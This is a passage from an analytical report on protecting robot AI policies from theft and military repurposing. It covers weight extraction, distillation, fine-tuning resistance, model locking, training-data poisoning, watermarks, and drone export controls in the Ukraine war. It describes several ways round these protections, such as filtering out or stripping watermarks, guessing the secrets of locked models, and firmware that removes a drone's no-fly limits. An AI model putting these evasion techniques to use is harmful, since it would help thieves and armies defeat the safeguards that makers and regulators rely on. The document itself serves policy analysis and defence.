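After a breach, the maker can issue new keys and refuse to send later models to robots running vulnerable software. This protects the later models but does nothing about copies of the old one. It also works only if an update can fix the flaw. If the flaw is in start-up code built permanently into the chip, every robot with that chip stays vulnerable, and the maker has to decide whether to keep sending those customers its newest weights. Offline customers also have to wait for a technician to bring the new keys.

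### How armed forces protect exported weapons

Armed forces have faced this problem for much longer. In 1958 an American Sidewinder missile hit a Chinese fighter and lodged in it without exploding. Soviet engineers studied the missile and produced a close copy, the K-13.

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on anti-tamper protection since 1999. Under it, weapons programmes are supposed to identify the technology that an enemy would most like to copy, and to protect it in case the weapon is sold abroad or lost in battle. Common methods include encrypting software and coating chips so that trying to remove the coating damages the chip. These measures are meant to delay an opponent and make copying more expensive, and the Pentagon doesn't expect them to hold forever.

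Weapons exporters also rely on measures outside the hardware. They often sell foreign customers less capable versions of their weapons. For some sensitive exports, such as Stinger missiles, US officials visit the buyer, check the storage site and count the missiles by serial number. These inspections are possible because the buyers are governments that want more weapons and spare parts.

A robot maker could copy the coatings and encryption at some cost, and sell last year's model abroad while keeping the newest at home. It could not send inspectors to thousands of warehouses. But delaying extraction helps a robot maker more than a missile maker, because a robot policy becomes obsolete much sooner than a missile design, which can stay useful for decades.

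### What each attacker could probably get

Whether a curious owner can extract the weights depends on the robot. If the weights are unencrypted and the owner has administrator access, copying them is no harder than copying any other file. Most owners would fail to break into a well-locked computer on their own, but specialists often publish their tools. Kühnapfel and colleagues, for example, offer a "jailbreak" for Tesla's Autopilot. A lock can therefore keep out nearly every owner for years, then fail against thousands of them in the week someone releases a working tool.

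A competitor with a laboratory could probably extract the weights from any robot that makers can build with a Jetson Thor today. A small team with cheap equipment got full control of Tesla's computer, which protects its weights better. The work might take months, but that is a guess because nobody has published an attempt on a locked robot. The theft might not be worth the legal risk, especially if the competitor could train an imitation from recordings of the robot instead. Extraction may become too expensive to be worthwhile for most companies if robot chips gain a protected GPU and never copy their keys into memory.

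Governments should assume that a capable state will eventually extract any model it can buy inside a robot. It can open as many chips as it needs without fear of being sued. Stealing the files from the developer may be easier. The only reliable way to keep weights from such a state is to keep them out of any robot it can obtain. A licensing officer could reasonably rely on good hardware protection to stop a small dealer in Chile from selling copies of a model, but not to protect a model in a robot that a foreign army is likely to acquire.

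## Can a copied or imitated policy be put to another use?

Someone who extracts a policy gets a model that already does certain jobs on a certain robot. The copy threatens more than the maker's profits only if its holder can adapt it at a reasonable cost, such as by moving it to another body or teaching it a new task on the same body. Someone who can't get the weights might instead rebuild the policy by distillation, using recordings of the robot at work.

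### The cost of a new body or a new task

Google DeepMind's tests of On-Device 2 give the best indication of how much data is needed to move a model to another robot body. The company used two robots that were not part of the model's training until its final stage, and measured how the success rate changed as the average hours of data per task increased.

| Robot | On-Device 1, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
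|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

All eight percentages are consistent with 45 attempts per measurement. If each measurement did use 45 attempts, chance could move the 53.3% by about 15 points either way, far too little to explain the gap between the two versions.

With little data, even the newer model almost always failed on the SO-101, so a thief who loads a copy onto an unfamiliar arm gains very little at first. The copy helps more once the thief records demonstrations, because a better model learns much more from the same recordings. A stolen copy of On-Device 2 would therefore reduce the amount of data its holder needs, and the reduction grows with each generation of models.

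Training a policy for a new task costs less on a familiar type of robot. In *Benchmarking Without Teaching*, a 2026 study of how to protect robot data, researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real two-armed robot with 100 demonstrations per task. The robot then handed over a cup in 90% of trials and washed a dish in 60%. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds and resetting the scene takes another 30, an operator can record 100 demonstrations in an hour and 40 minutes, and enough for ten tasks in about 17 hours. The wages for that time are small compared with the price of the robot. But π0 is free to download, so anyone can already repurpose a policy at this price without stealing one.

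These results are little evidence about robots that walk. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 mainly on standing robots, and the open models that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned with 100 demonstrations per task never completed a task on a humanoid. Nobody has published a comparable test of military tasks either. Many of these would be harder than washing dishes, because the robot would work outdoors, against people who try to confuse it, and often with only one attempt. Others would need no new training. A policy that moves crates in a warehouse can also move crates of ammunition, and an army that wants this can buy the robot instead of copying the policy.

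### Rebuilding a policy from recordings

Several teams distilled robot policies in 2026, mostly to make them smaller or better. Their results also show what an imitator could achieve. In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation*, Shi, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran two large policies on simulated LIBERO tasks and kept the successful attempts. They then trained a 158-million-parameter student on the camera images and the teacher policy's actions from those attempts. A general vision-language model added written descriptions of each scene during training, for example that the gripper was closing on a bowl.

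The student of OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, against 74.0% for its teacher. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in 66.7%. A student of π0.5 reached 94.5%, against 90.5% for its teacher, perhaps because its training data left out the teacher's failures. Training a student took about 22 hours on one graphics processor, and descriptions for 81,000 images cost about $7. Shi and colleagues chose the training settings for the OpenVLA student by its results on the same tests, so that comparison probably overstates the student's performance a little.

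An imitator who buys a locked robot may be unable to read the actions its policy chooses, but can usually measure its joint positions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, tested whether joint positions are enough to imitate a policy. They recorded 1,280 attempts by a "teacher" policy to put an object on a plate, and kept eight joint positions from ten moments in each attempt, about 102,000 numbers. A second network learned to tell the teacher's postures from those of the "student", the policy being trained to imitate it. The student practised in a simulator and earned a reward whenever its posture looked like the teacher's.

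After 76,800 practice attempts, the student got the object onto the plate 76.6% of the time, up from 26.2% at the start. The teacher did so 93.8% of the time. But the object was still on the plate at the end in only 58.6% of the student's attempts. In one attempt at an earlier stage of training, the student put the object down correctly and then took it off again. The reward depended only on the arm's posture, so it gave the student no information about where the object was.

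Zhu and Wang gave their student an easier job than an imitator would face. The student had the same design and body as its teacher, and the experiment covered one simulated task. On a real robot, 76,800 attempts of ten seconds each would take almost nine days without a break, and someone would have to put the object back after each one.

A policy trained on a small number of recordings can also perform worse than the policy it imitates. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) describes a specialist policy that succeeded every time it took over the difficult part of a task. A general policy fine-tuned on ten of the specialist's recordings succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. It copied the specialist's accidental jitter along with the useful movements, and the recordings contained few examples of how to recover when its own mistakes led to unfamiliar situations.

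Distillation therefore works best for someone who can record many examples of exactly the behaviour they want. A competitor who films and measures a warehouse robot for months might get a model that handles boxes well. That model would not be able to learn other tasks from a few examples, as the original can, unless it was built on an open model that already had this ability. An army with an unusual task would have nothing suitable to record, so the original weights are more useful for repurposing than an imitation.

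### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If repurposing depends on fine-tuning, a developer could try to make fine-tuning fail. The usual method is to repeatedly fine-tune a temporary copy for the forbidden purpose during training, measure how well that worked, and adjust the original weights so that the next attempt works less well. In 2024, researchers applied one such method, TAR, to an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the protections held through hundreds of steps of further training. Other researchers later broke the protections by changing details of the fine-tuning, such as its settings.

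Work on this problem has focused on language models. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists harmful fine-tuning among the main attacks on AI models, and the specialised survey it cites on the subject covers only language models. There seems to be no published method for robot policies.

Deciding what to block would also be harder for a robot's developer than for a language model's. A language model can do without detailed knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, because few customers need it. A robot uses the same movements to lift medicine and ammunition, so training that blocked one would damage the other. The developer could block all fine-tuning, but then a factory would need the maker's help every time it wanted to teach its robot to handle a new part. Resistance to fine-tuning might still work for a narrow skill with no civilian equivalent, such as operating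 a particular weapon, if the developer could rehearse that skill safely.

### Weights that need a secret from the device

Encryption protects a file until the robot decrypts it. Another approach scrambles the model itself, so that it only works on a chip with the right secret. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes a simple version for small networks. The scheme uses a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number that the chip can reproduce but nobody can copy onto another chip. It reverses the sign of some columns of weights and swaps others, depending on the bits of this number.

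Suppose the secret begins 1, 0, 1 and the first three columns each contain one weight: 4, 7 and 2. The file stores them as −4, 7 and −2. The original chip flips the first and third signs back before it runs the network, but a stolen copy on another chip computes with the wrong values.

*LLA* (2025) describes a similar way to scramble the calculation in large generative models. The developer adjusts a finished model so that some intermediate values come out in the wrong order, and small circuits in the AI chip restore the order if they hold the key. The developer can then send the scrambled model over a public network. A wrong key is meant to make the model perform much worse.

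Scrambling a model is a weak protection because the scrambled version still contains a lot of information about the original. An attacker can guess part of the secret, run the model to see whether its answers improve, and keep the good guesses. This wouldn't work against good encryption, where a key that is almost right reveals nothing. The PUF paper presents an attack on the scheme it describes. Oesch and colleagues report that the attack on HPNN, an earlier locking method, combined the locked model's design and weights with the scores it gave in response to queries.

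Robot makers also lack suitable hardware. *LLA* needs extra circuits in the AI chip. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) identifies the lack of a method for tying a model to one device that works on unmodified chips. It examines 37 proposals for software-only physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and finds that many papers using that label require hardware changes.

Even a perfect lock of this kind, like encryption, would not stop the owner from misusing the original robot or recording it to train an imitation.

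### Demonstrations that spoil training

A developer that publishes robot recordings may want others to test policies on them without training on them. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* presents a method for this called MUTE, which adds faint noise to each camera image, changing no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise pattern depends on the robot's next action. A model trained on these images learns to predict the action from the noise and largely stops learning from the scene. It then fails on a real robot, whose camera images lack the noise.

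The researchers trained SmolVLA on clean and altered recordings, and then tested it in clean simulations.

| Test suite | Success after clean training | Success after training on altered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 7.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 0.4% |
| Meta-World | 62.6% | 33.4% |
| RoboTwin | 78.4% | 17.0% |

After training on altered recordings, π0 failed every trial of the cup and dish tasks on the real two-armed robot. On LIBERO, a public SmolVLA policy trained on clean recordings made almost the same prediction errors on altered images as on clean ones, so the altered recordings remained useful for testing.

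The noise gave weaker protection when the trainer used a different model or altered the images. OpenVLA, which the noise was not designed for, reached 26.0% on LIBERO-Spatial. Converting the images to grey before training raised SmolVLA from 7.0% to 23.4%, and reducing the number of shades raised it to 30.4%. A modified noise pattern withstood the grey conversion. The researchers trained each configuration only once and assumed that the trainer had no other demonstrations.

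That assumption fails for most people who have a robot, because they can record clean demonstrations with their own cameras, including recordings of the policy they want to imitate. MUTE can therefore protect a published dataset, but it can't stop the owner of a G2 from retraining the robot. The paper acknowledges that MUTE also creates a safety problem, because a developer who unknowingly trains on altered data may sell a robot that fails around people.

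### Three ways to recognise a copy

A watermark lets the owner recognise a copy but does not stop anyone from using it. The three main proposals for robots put the mark in different places, which determines who can remove it.

*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark hidden in the random noise that a model like π0.5 refines into actions each time it makes a plan. In up to five plans per attempt, the owner's software replaces this noise with numbers generated from a secret key. The numbers are distributed exactly like ordinary noise, so nobody can spot them without the key. To check a suspect robot, the verifier records the commands that reach its motors and uses the owner's model to search for the starting noise that would have produced them. The verifier then compares the result with the key and with 32 decoys.

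The team tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA, a "world-action" model that predicts how the scene will change before it chooses actions. The mark changed success rates by at most seven percentage points, and sometimes improved them. An owner can also give every customer a different key. After 16 attempts, the verifier picked the right key out of 33 every time.

A reseller with a locked robot can try to hide the mark by strongly smoothing the commands or adding jitter. In one of the four combinations of model and test suite, these methods reduced detection to below 20%, even after 64 attempts, while the robot still did its tasks. A thief who has extracted the weights can remove the mark completely, and much more easily, by running them with ordinary noise. This works because the mark is in the software that draws the random numbers. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the suspect cannot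 open the software.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, which puts an ownership mark in a model's weights by fine-tuning it on images that contain a faint hidden message. The robot behaves normally afterward. To check a suspect model, the verifier temporarily replaces two parts, the one that passes visual information to the language model and the one that produces actions, with detection parts that output a confidence that the model carries the mark.

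The mark is harder to remove because it stays with the file. Detection confidence remained close to 100% after the model was fine-tuned on different tasks and after it was compressed to 4 bits. The mark also survived one kind of distillation, but in that test the student copied its teacher's internal representations, which someone who only records a robot cannot see. The verifier also needs access to the model's internal parts, and an uncooperative suspect could connect the verifier to a different model.

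Sun and colleagues tested too few unrelated models to establish how often the detector would be wrong, so a confidence of 99.9% does not mean that false accusations are as rare as one in a thousand. An early version of the detector, without the replacement visual part, gave an unmarked model a confidence of 98%. The final version gave the same model 0.01%.

CoNoCo, from the University of Cambridge, is the only one of the three that can work at a distance. Some policies add small random variations to their movements. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) replaces these with variations generated from a key and concentrated in a secret range of frequencies. The detector estimates the robot's speed from a recording and checks whether the variations in speed in that range match the key. This can work even though the robot's weight and motors alter the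 signal before it appears as movement.

The team used a motion-capture system to detect the mark on a real wheeled robot. They detected it from ordinary video only in simulation. Detection needed about 1,000 policy steps, or 50 seconds on the real robot, and the cameras had a clear view throughout. In its current form, the method does not work on a policy without random variation.

Researchers disagree about how easily someone could filter out such a mark. Liu and colleagues added a regular wobble of one to two cycles per second to the actions of π0.5, then filtered out those frequencies. Detection in a single attempt fell from 82% to 17%, and the movements changed only slightly. Amir and colleagues, writing before that test, argue that a filter also removes part of the robot's useful motion, and demonstrate this with an artificial signal that has 60% of its content in the secret range. But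 they advise owners to choose frequencies that the robot uses little, so a filter would remove less of the useful motion. Anyone who finds the range can probably remove the mark easily, and someone with the weights can replace the random variations anyway.

| Watermark | What the verifier needs | Detection | After fine-tuning | After imitation from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Permission to run the robot, its inputs and motor commands | 100% after 16 attempts, with false alarms set at 1% | Still 100%, if the owner's software supplies the noise | No better than guessing |
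| GuardVLA | Access to parts inside the model | Confidence of 99.7–100% for marked models, at most 0.6% for others | Close to 100% | Not tested on recordings alone |
| CoNoCo | A clear recording of about 1,000 policy steps | Nearly perfect from simulated video | No result reported | Discussed but not tested |

An imitation is the hardest copy to recognise. Liu and colleagues made a version of their mark that repeats the same patterns, and a student picked up enough of it for fairly good detection. However, others can find this version more easily, and it allows fewer distinct keys. *PDF* (2026) describes another approach, in which a device's fingerprint slightly shifts the scores a model gives to each possible answer, and a student trained on those scores inherits the shift. Its tests used image classifiers and simulated fingerprints. The result may not carry over to robots, because a robot's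 buyer usually sees movements, not scores.

### How weak signals add up, and when they mislead

Suppose each attempt by a suspect robot gets a score for how well it matches the key. Scores average 0 for unmarked robots and 1 for marked robots, but both vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. A single attempt is poor evidence, because many unmarked robots score above 1 and many marked ones score below 0.

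Adding the scores of 16 attempts separates the two groups. The average total for a marked robot is 16. If the attempts are independent, chance variation grows only with the square root of their number, so the total's standard deviation is 4. A threshold of 2.33 × 4 = 9.3 wrongly flags 1% of innocent robots and correctly flags 95% of marked ones.

| Attempts | Average total for a marked robot | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Marked robots detected |
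|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 37% |
| 16 | 16 | 9.3 | 95% |
| 25 | 25 | 11.6 | 99.6% |

Suppose customs officers test 10,000 robots a year, and ten of those robots carry a stolen policy. With 16 attempts per robot, the officers find nine or ten of the stolen copies but also wrongly stop about 100 others, so fewer than one in ten of the robots they stop carries a stolen policy.

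With a stricter threshold, officers could limit false alarms to one in a million and still detect 95% of stolen copies, but they would need 41 attempts per robot. If each attempt takes 13 seconds, as in one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, the robot would have to move for only about nine minutes. But officers would also have to unpack every robot and give it a suitable task, and the owner's model would have to analyse the results. It makes more sense to test a robot only if its papers or a tip have already made officers suspicious.

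More attempts don't remove an error that repeats in each one. Liu and colleagues chose a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, but for unmarked LingBot-VA in one test suite the actual rate was 2.0% with one attempt and 2.4% with 16. The model's ordinary movements slightly resembled the key, so every attempt added the same small error. The team measured false-alarm rates for wrong keys down to about one in a thousand, and their estimates of lower rates assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

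A court would face the same difficulties and others. As the customs example shows, a false-alarm rate of 1% does not make the defendant 99% likely to be guilty. The owner would need to show how the test performs on unrelated policies, including policies fine-tuned from the same public model. The defence could demand the secret key to check the result, and anyone who learns the key may be able to forge the mark. To limit that risk, the court could ask an independent expert to hold the key. Liu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their method in legal disputes.

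A match also doesn't prove who leaked the model. Oesch and colleagues point out that if all customers share one mark, it identifies the maker but not the customer who leaked the model. An individual key shows whose copy it was, but that customer may have sold the robot lawfully, or a thief may have taken the model from it.

### Controls that a watermark could support

Watermarks work best with controls that already give someone the right to inspect. A maker could put a different key in each customer's robots and reserve the right in the contract to run 16 test attempts a year. If a robot with the Chilean firm's key turned up at a dealer in another country, the maker would have a good reason to question the firm and refuse to renew its licence. An exporting government could also require such keys and tests as a condition of a licence, to help enforce a ban on resale.

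An importing country could use a watermark to check whether a robot runs the policy its maker declared. Amir and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of certified signatures for this purpose. The check would work for makers that want approval and cooperate with the test. But if the mark were missing, the regulator would not know which other policy the robot was running. And if the mark survives fine-tuning, the regulator could not use it to detect that someone had retrained the policy since its approval.

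Watermarks are much less useful against theft by a state. Only GuardVLA's mark stays in extracted weights, and a foreign army will not give the verifier access to its robots. CoNoCo needs no permission, but an army with the weights can switch off the variations CoNoCo relies on. None of these marks can stop a copy from running or reveal what its holder is using it for. To prevent a use, and not just prove later where the policy came from, a government has to control who gets the robot or the weights.

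## Have controls on dual-use drones held?

Civilian drones are the closest precedent for controlling robots that ship with their software. They are cheap and sold almost everywhere, and both armies in Ukraine have turned them into weapons on a huge scale. Three kinds of control applied to them before or during that war: an international agreement on missile technology, Chinese export licences, and limits that manufacturers programmed into the drones.

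### Missile rules and small drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an agreement among 35 states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Its founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and they included drones because a large drone can also carry a nuclear weapon. Members are supposed to refuse almost every export of drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They decide case by case on drones that can fly that far with a smaller load.

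The American Reaper falls into the strict category, which limited US sales for years. Some customers went elsewhere. Jordan, for example, bought armed drones from China, which is not a member, after the United States turned it down. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km/h, including the Reaper, as if they belonged in the lenient category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review large drones much as it reviews crewed military aircraft. The United States made both changes by reinterpreting the agreed text, which stayed the same.

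Neither version of the rule affects the small drones that matter most in Ukraine. The Mavic 3, a Chinese camera drone that both armies use to find targets, weighs about 0.9 kg and can fly 30 km at most. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has a range of 40–60 km in its electric version. Limits on payload and range can restrict a few large machines, but small drones are dangerous because armies use so many of them. China's thresholds for robot dogs are also based on the performance of each body, so they could miss large numbers of cheap robot dogs in the same way.

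### China's controls from 2023 to 2026

China makes most of the world's small drones and their parts, so its export rules matter more than the MTCR's. From September 2023 it required licences for drone engines above 16 kilowatts and for certain infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also temporarily controlled some long-endurance civilian drones. A year later it dropped that temporary control but added more parts to the list, such as precise motion sensors for navigation. It kept a ban on exporting any civilian drone for military use. The ban applies if the exporter knows or should know what the buyer intends, so a dealer who asks no questions can often claim not to have known.

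In August 2026 China tightened its drone export controls for the United States only. Announcement No. 34 requires strict case-by-case review of listed drones, key parts and technology, and excludes them from simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026). The announcement adds no items to the control list, so ordinary camera drones that didn't need a licence before still don't need one.

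China's Commerce Ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. But Wu and Leung (2026), in *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports*, report that the ministry also presented the day's measures as a response to American restrictions, including the FCC's ban on Chinese drones. A government that uses licences as a bargaining tool may relax them in the next trade deal, regardless of how armies are using the drones.

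### DJI's no-fly zones and modified firmware

DJI, the Shenzhen company that makes the Mavic, sells most of the world's consumer drones. For years its firmware stopped owners from flying near airports and other sensitive sites. In 2017 the company also blocked flights over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State had been dropping grenades from small drones.

In March 2022 Ukraine asked DJI to disable the drones that Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could create a no-fly zone over the whole country if Ukraine formally requested one. The zone would ground Ukrainian drones too, and it would affect only drones whose owners connected them to the internet and installed a software update. In April DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying its drones from shops and dealers elsewhere.

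Russian programmers then produced replacement firmware called 1001, which removes DJI's height limits and no-fly zones and helps hide the pilot's position. They distribute it through terminals connected to their own servers. In July 2025 hackers broke into those servers, and the developers told users to disconnect the terminals. By removing DJI's controls this way, the Russian army had become dependent on the programmers' update system. But an attack on the servers could only delay new installations, because a modified drone can fly without them.

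In January 2025, DJI replaced its mandatory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. A government that relies on a manufacturer's voluntary restrictions has no guarantee that the manufacturer will keep them.

### The supplies that stopped

China showed in October 2024 that it could cut off a particular customer when it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, after Washington approved a sale of the company's drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its only battery supplier, began rationing customers to one battery per drone, and said it did not expect a new supplier until the following spring.

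This worked because Skydio was well known and needed a steady supply of one particular battery. Small purchases are harder to block, since a Russian volunteer who wants ten Mavics can buy them through a relative in Kazakhstan.

The United States also kept the Gray Eagle, an armed drone with a wingspan of 17 metres, out of the war by declining to supply it. Ukraine asked for the drone in 2022. In November of that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had refused, partly because it feared Russia would recover the drone's technology from a wreck. Withholding a drone is practical when one government controls a few hundred of them, but nobody has that control over the Mavic.

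### Longer routes and higher prices

Most controls delayed drones and parts or raised their prices. Trade figures show several of the indirect routes. *The New York Times* reported that Chinese companies shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2023, but only about $200,000 worth directly to Ukraine. Ukraine bought most of its Chinese drones through European intermediaries. Kazakhstan exported about $1.2 million worth of drones to Russia in 2022, after exporting none the year before.

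China's 2023 export licensing rules had some effect on Russian buyers. That October, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that the rules had seriously complicated deliveries and caused shortages of parts such as thermal cameras.

Larger parts got through as well. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a Chinese firm was shipping engines labelled as industrial refrigeration units to a Russian maker of long-range attack drones. The engines produce about 37 kilowatts, more than twice China's export-control threshold. The shipments should therefore have needed a licence, but a customs officer who trusted the label would have had no reason to ask for one.

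Sanctions have raised the prices Russia pays for restricted goods. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that the prices of restricted goods sold by China to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. The calculation covers many products besides drone parts, and it measures the effect of Western sanctions rather than China's own rules. But it suggests that Russia still gets many restricted goods, though at much higher prices.

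Drone use kept growing after DJI stopped selling to either side. A year later, in May 2023, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine said it made more than two million in 2024, many of them small attack drones built from Chinese parts.

Buyers also replaced the parts they could not rely on. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones that it said contained no Chinese components. On the Russian side, volunteers designed the Molniya, a small plane made of foam and plywood, around civilian electronics because these are hard to restrict. CSIS puts its initial cost at about $300. The Russian government later paid to expand production, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

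### NVIDIA computers in Russian weapons

Controls have also failed to keep AI computers out of Russian weapons. The Jetson Orin, which robot makers used before the Thor, is a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found one in Russia's V2U drone and published its findings in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's conclusion that the drone can search for and select targets on its own.

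The V2U compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it can navigate when Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite signals. Early versions also let an operator take control of the drone through the mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card, according to United24 Media. Drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem, CSIS reports, so Ukrainian jammers had no control signal to interrupt.

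CSIS reports that the V2U finds its targets with YOLOv5, an object-recognition model that anyone can download. The small version of YOLOv5 has about 7 million parameters and takes up about 15 MB, so no plausible threshold for training computation would cover it. CSIS also says the drone recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which gives each object it detects a category such as "truck".

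Investigators have since found the same type of module in other weapons.

| Weapon | When the find became public | Evidence of what the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 2025 | Recovered software, reportedly including YOLOv5 |
| Shahed-136 with a camera | June 2025 | Compares camera pictures with stored models to guide the drone or choose a target |
| S-71M cruise missile | August 2026 | None published; investigators infer from the module that it may use AI |
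| Molniya attack drone | August 2026 | Terrain pictures and code listing types of target |

The Shahed entry comes from Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), and the missile find comes from Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counted nine NVIDIA entries in the agency's database of captured parts in November. Each entry describes a part found in a weapon, so the total doesn't show how many modules Russia has obtained.

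### The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya case has the most detail about what was on board. On 6 July 2026, one of these drones killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas, and *The New York Times* published their findings. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons for thinking the drones chose their own targets: the drones carried cameras and Jetson Orins but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting.

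An operator had apparently sent the drone towards the petrol station and left its software to select a target there, such as a propane tank. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

These findings come from one side in the war, but outsiders checked some of them. The newspaper's reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecked drones, and NVIDIA confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin. The claim that no human chose the final target is based on the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code, which only Ukrainian experts have examined.

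The Molniya's software was not encrypted, so the experts could view the stored terrain pictures and read which types of object the drone would attack. They could presumably also have copied the model's weights, though the published accounts mention only pictures and code. Because the experts had no encryption to break, the case doesn't show how well tamper resistance would work in a robot.

### How the modules reached Russia

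NVIDIA stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, yet the module in the S-71M missile dates from March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). NVIDIA said that Jetsons are widely available from resellers and that it cannot track each one after it is sold. The company earlier told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls. But a distributor can lawfully sell a module to a buyer in a third country, who then sends it to Russia. The chip-tracking bill in Congress would not help, because a Jetson Orin is even further below the bill's performance threshold than a Thor is.

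Drone parts can reach Russia through a different country from the one whose companies made them. CSIS examined data on 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones and found that American companies accounted for 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, while Chinese companies accounted for less than 9% of all the parts. Yet The Insider reports that, according to Ukrainian authorities, about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China. American rules on manufacturers therefore do little if nobody can control the companies that resell their parts.

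BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* reports that one of the modules sat on a circuit board marked "Made in China", but that nobody knows exactly how Russian manufacturers got it. Ukrainian intelligence named one Russian and two Chinese companies among the V2U's suppliers.

A higher price is unlikely to deter an army. If diversion raised the price of a $500 module by 87%, the average increase that Simola found, the army would pay $435 more per drone. Fitting a module to all 2,200 Molniya-2s launched in September 2025 would then have cost an extra $957,000, about the price of 19 Lancets, which are more sophisticated Russian attack drones that cost about $50,000 each.

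A complete ban on selling Jetsons would hurt many lawful users, including Western arms makers. Calibre Defence names Helsing and Skydio among the companies that use them.

### Did anyone reuse a captured model?

None of the published accounts reports that Ukraine, or anyone else, has used a captured Russian model. An army that did so would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. But Ukraine would also have little to gain, because the Molniya's model detects petrol stations and propane tanks in pictures of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian drone needs to recognise other things.

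Training a replacement is easy too. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* describes a developer who spent two weeks preparing pictures and set out to train two versions of a public YOLO model in 48 hours. A captured model may be more useful to defenders, who could use it to test whether a net or paint hides a fuel tank.

The clearest sign of software moving from civilian to military use comes from ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet attack drone and also sells civilian drones that look for fires and damaged energy equipment. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last part of an attack. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the AI software on ZALA's civilian drones, and concluded that the two probably share the same design. The similar names are suggestive, but nobody has published a comparison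 of the code. If CSIS is right, ZALA needed no export licence or stolen weights, because it already owned the software.

Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, sells a system called Mushtra-E that retrains drones' recognition models on pictures from the user's own flights. One version is for units in the field. A customer with such a tool does not need the original developer to add new targets. Supporters of controls have the same worry about robots that buyers can fine-tune.

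### How robots differ from drones

Robots would be harder for an army to obtain in such numbers. A few Chinese companies dominate both industries, but DJI's dominance did not let anyone control the supply of attack drones in the war, because hundreds of workshops could build them from hobby parts. Robots would be easier to control only if workshops could not build them in the same way.

For now, most robots cannot be built as easily as small drones. A small quadcopter needs four simple motors, a battery and a flight controller that runs free software. A typical robot dog has 12 joints, each with its own motor, gearbox and position sensor, and all of them must react together many times a second. An army that wanted to build 1,000 robot dogs would need 12,000 joints, enough to attract attention. Cheap copies of the motor units may make the joints easier to get.

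Price is another obstacle. Deep Robotics' industrial robot dogs cost an average of about $40,000 each, the price of more than 100 of the original Molniyas. But cheaper machines are easy to divert. At a Moscow arms fair in August 2022, a Russian company showed a robot dog with a rocket launcher on its back. Observers recognised it under its black cloth as a Unitree Go1, which anyone could order for about $3,000.

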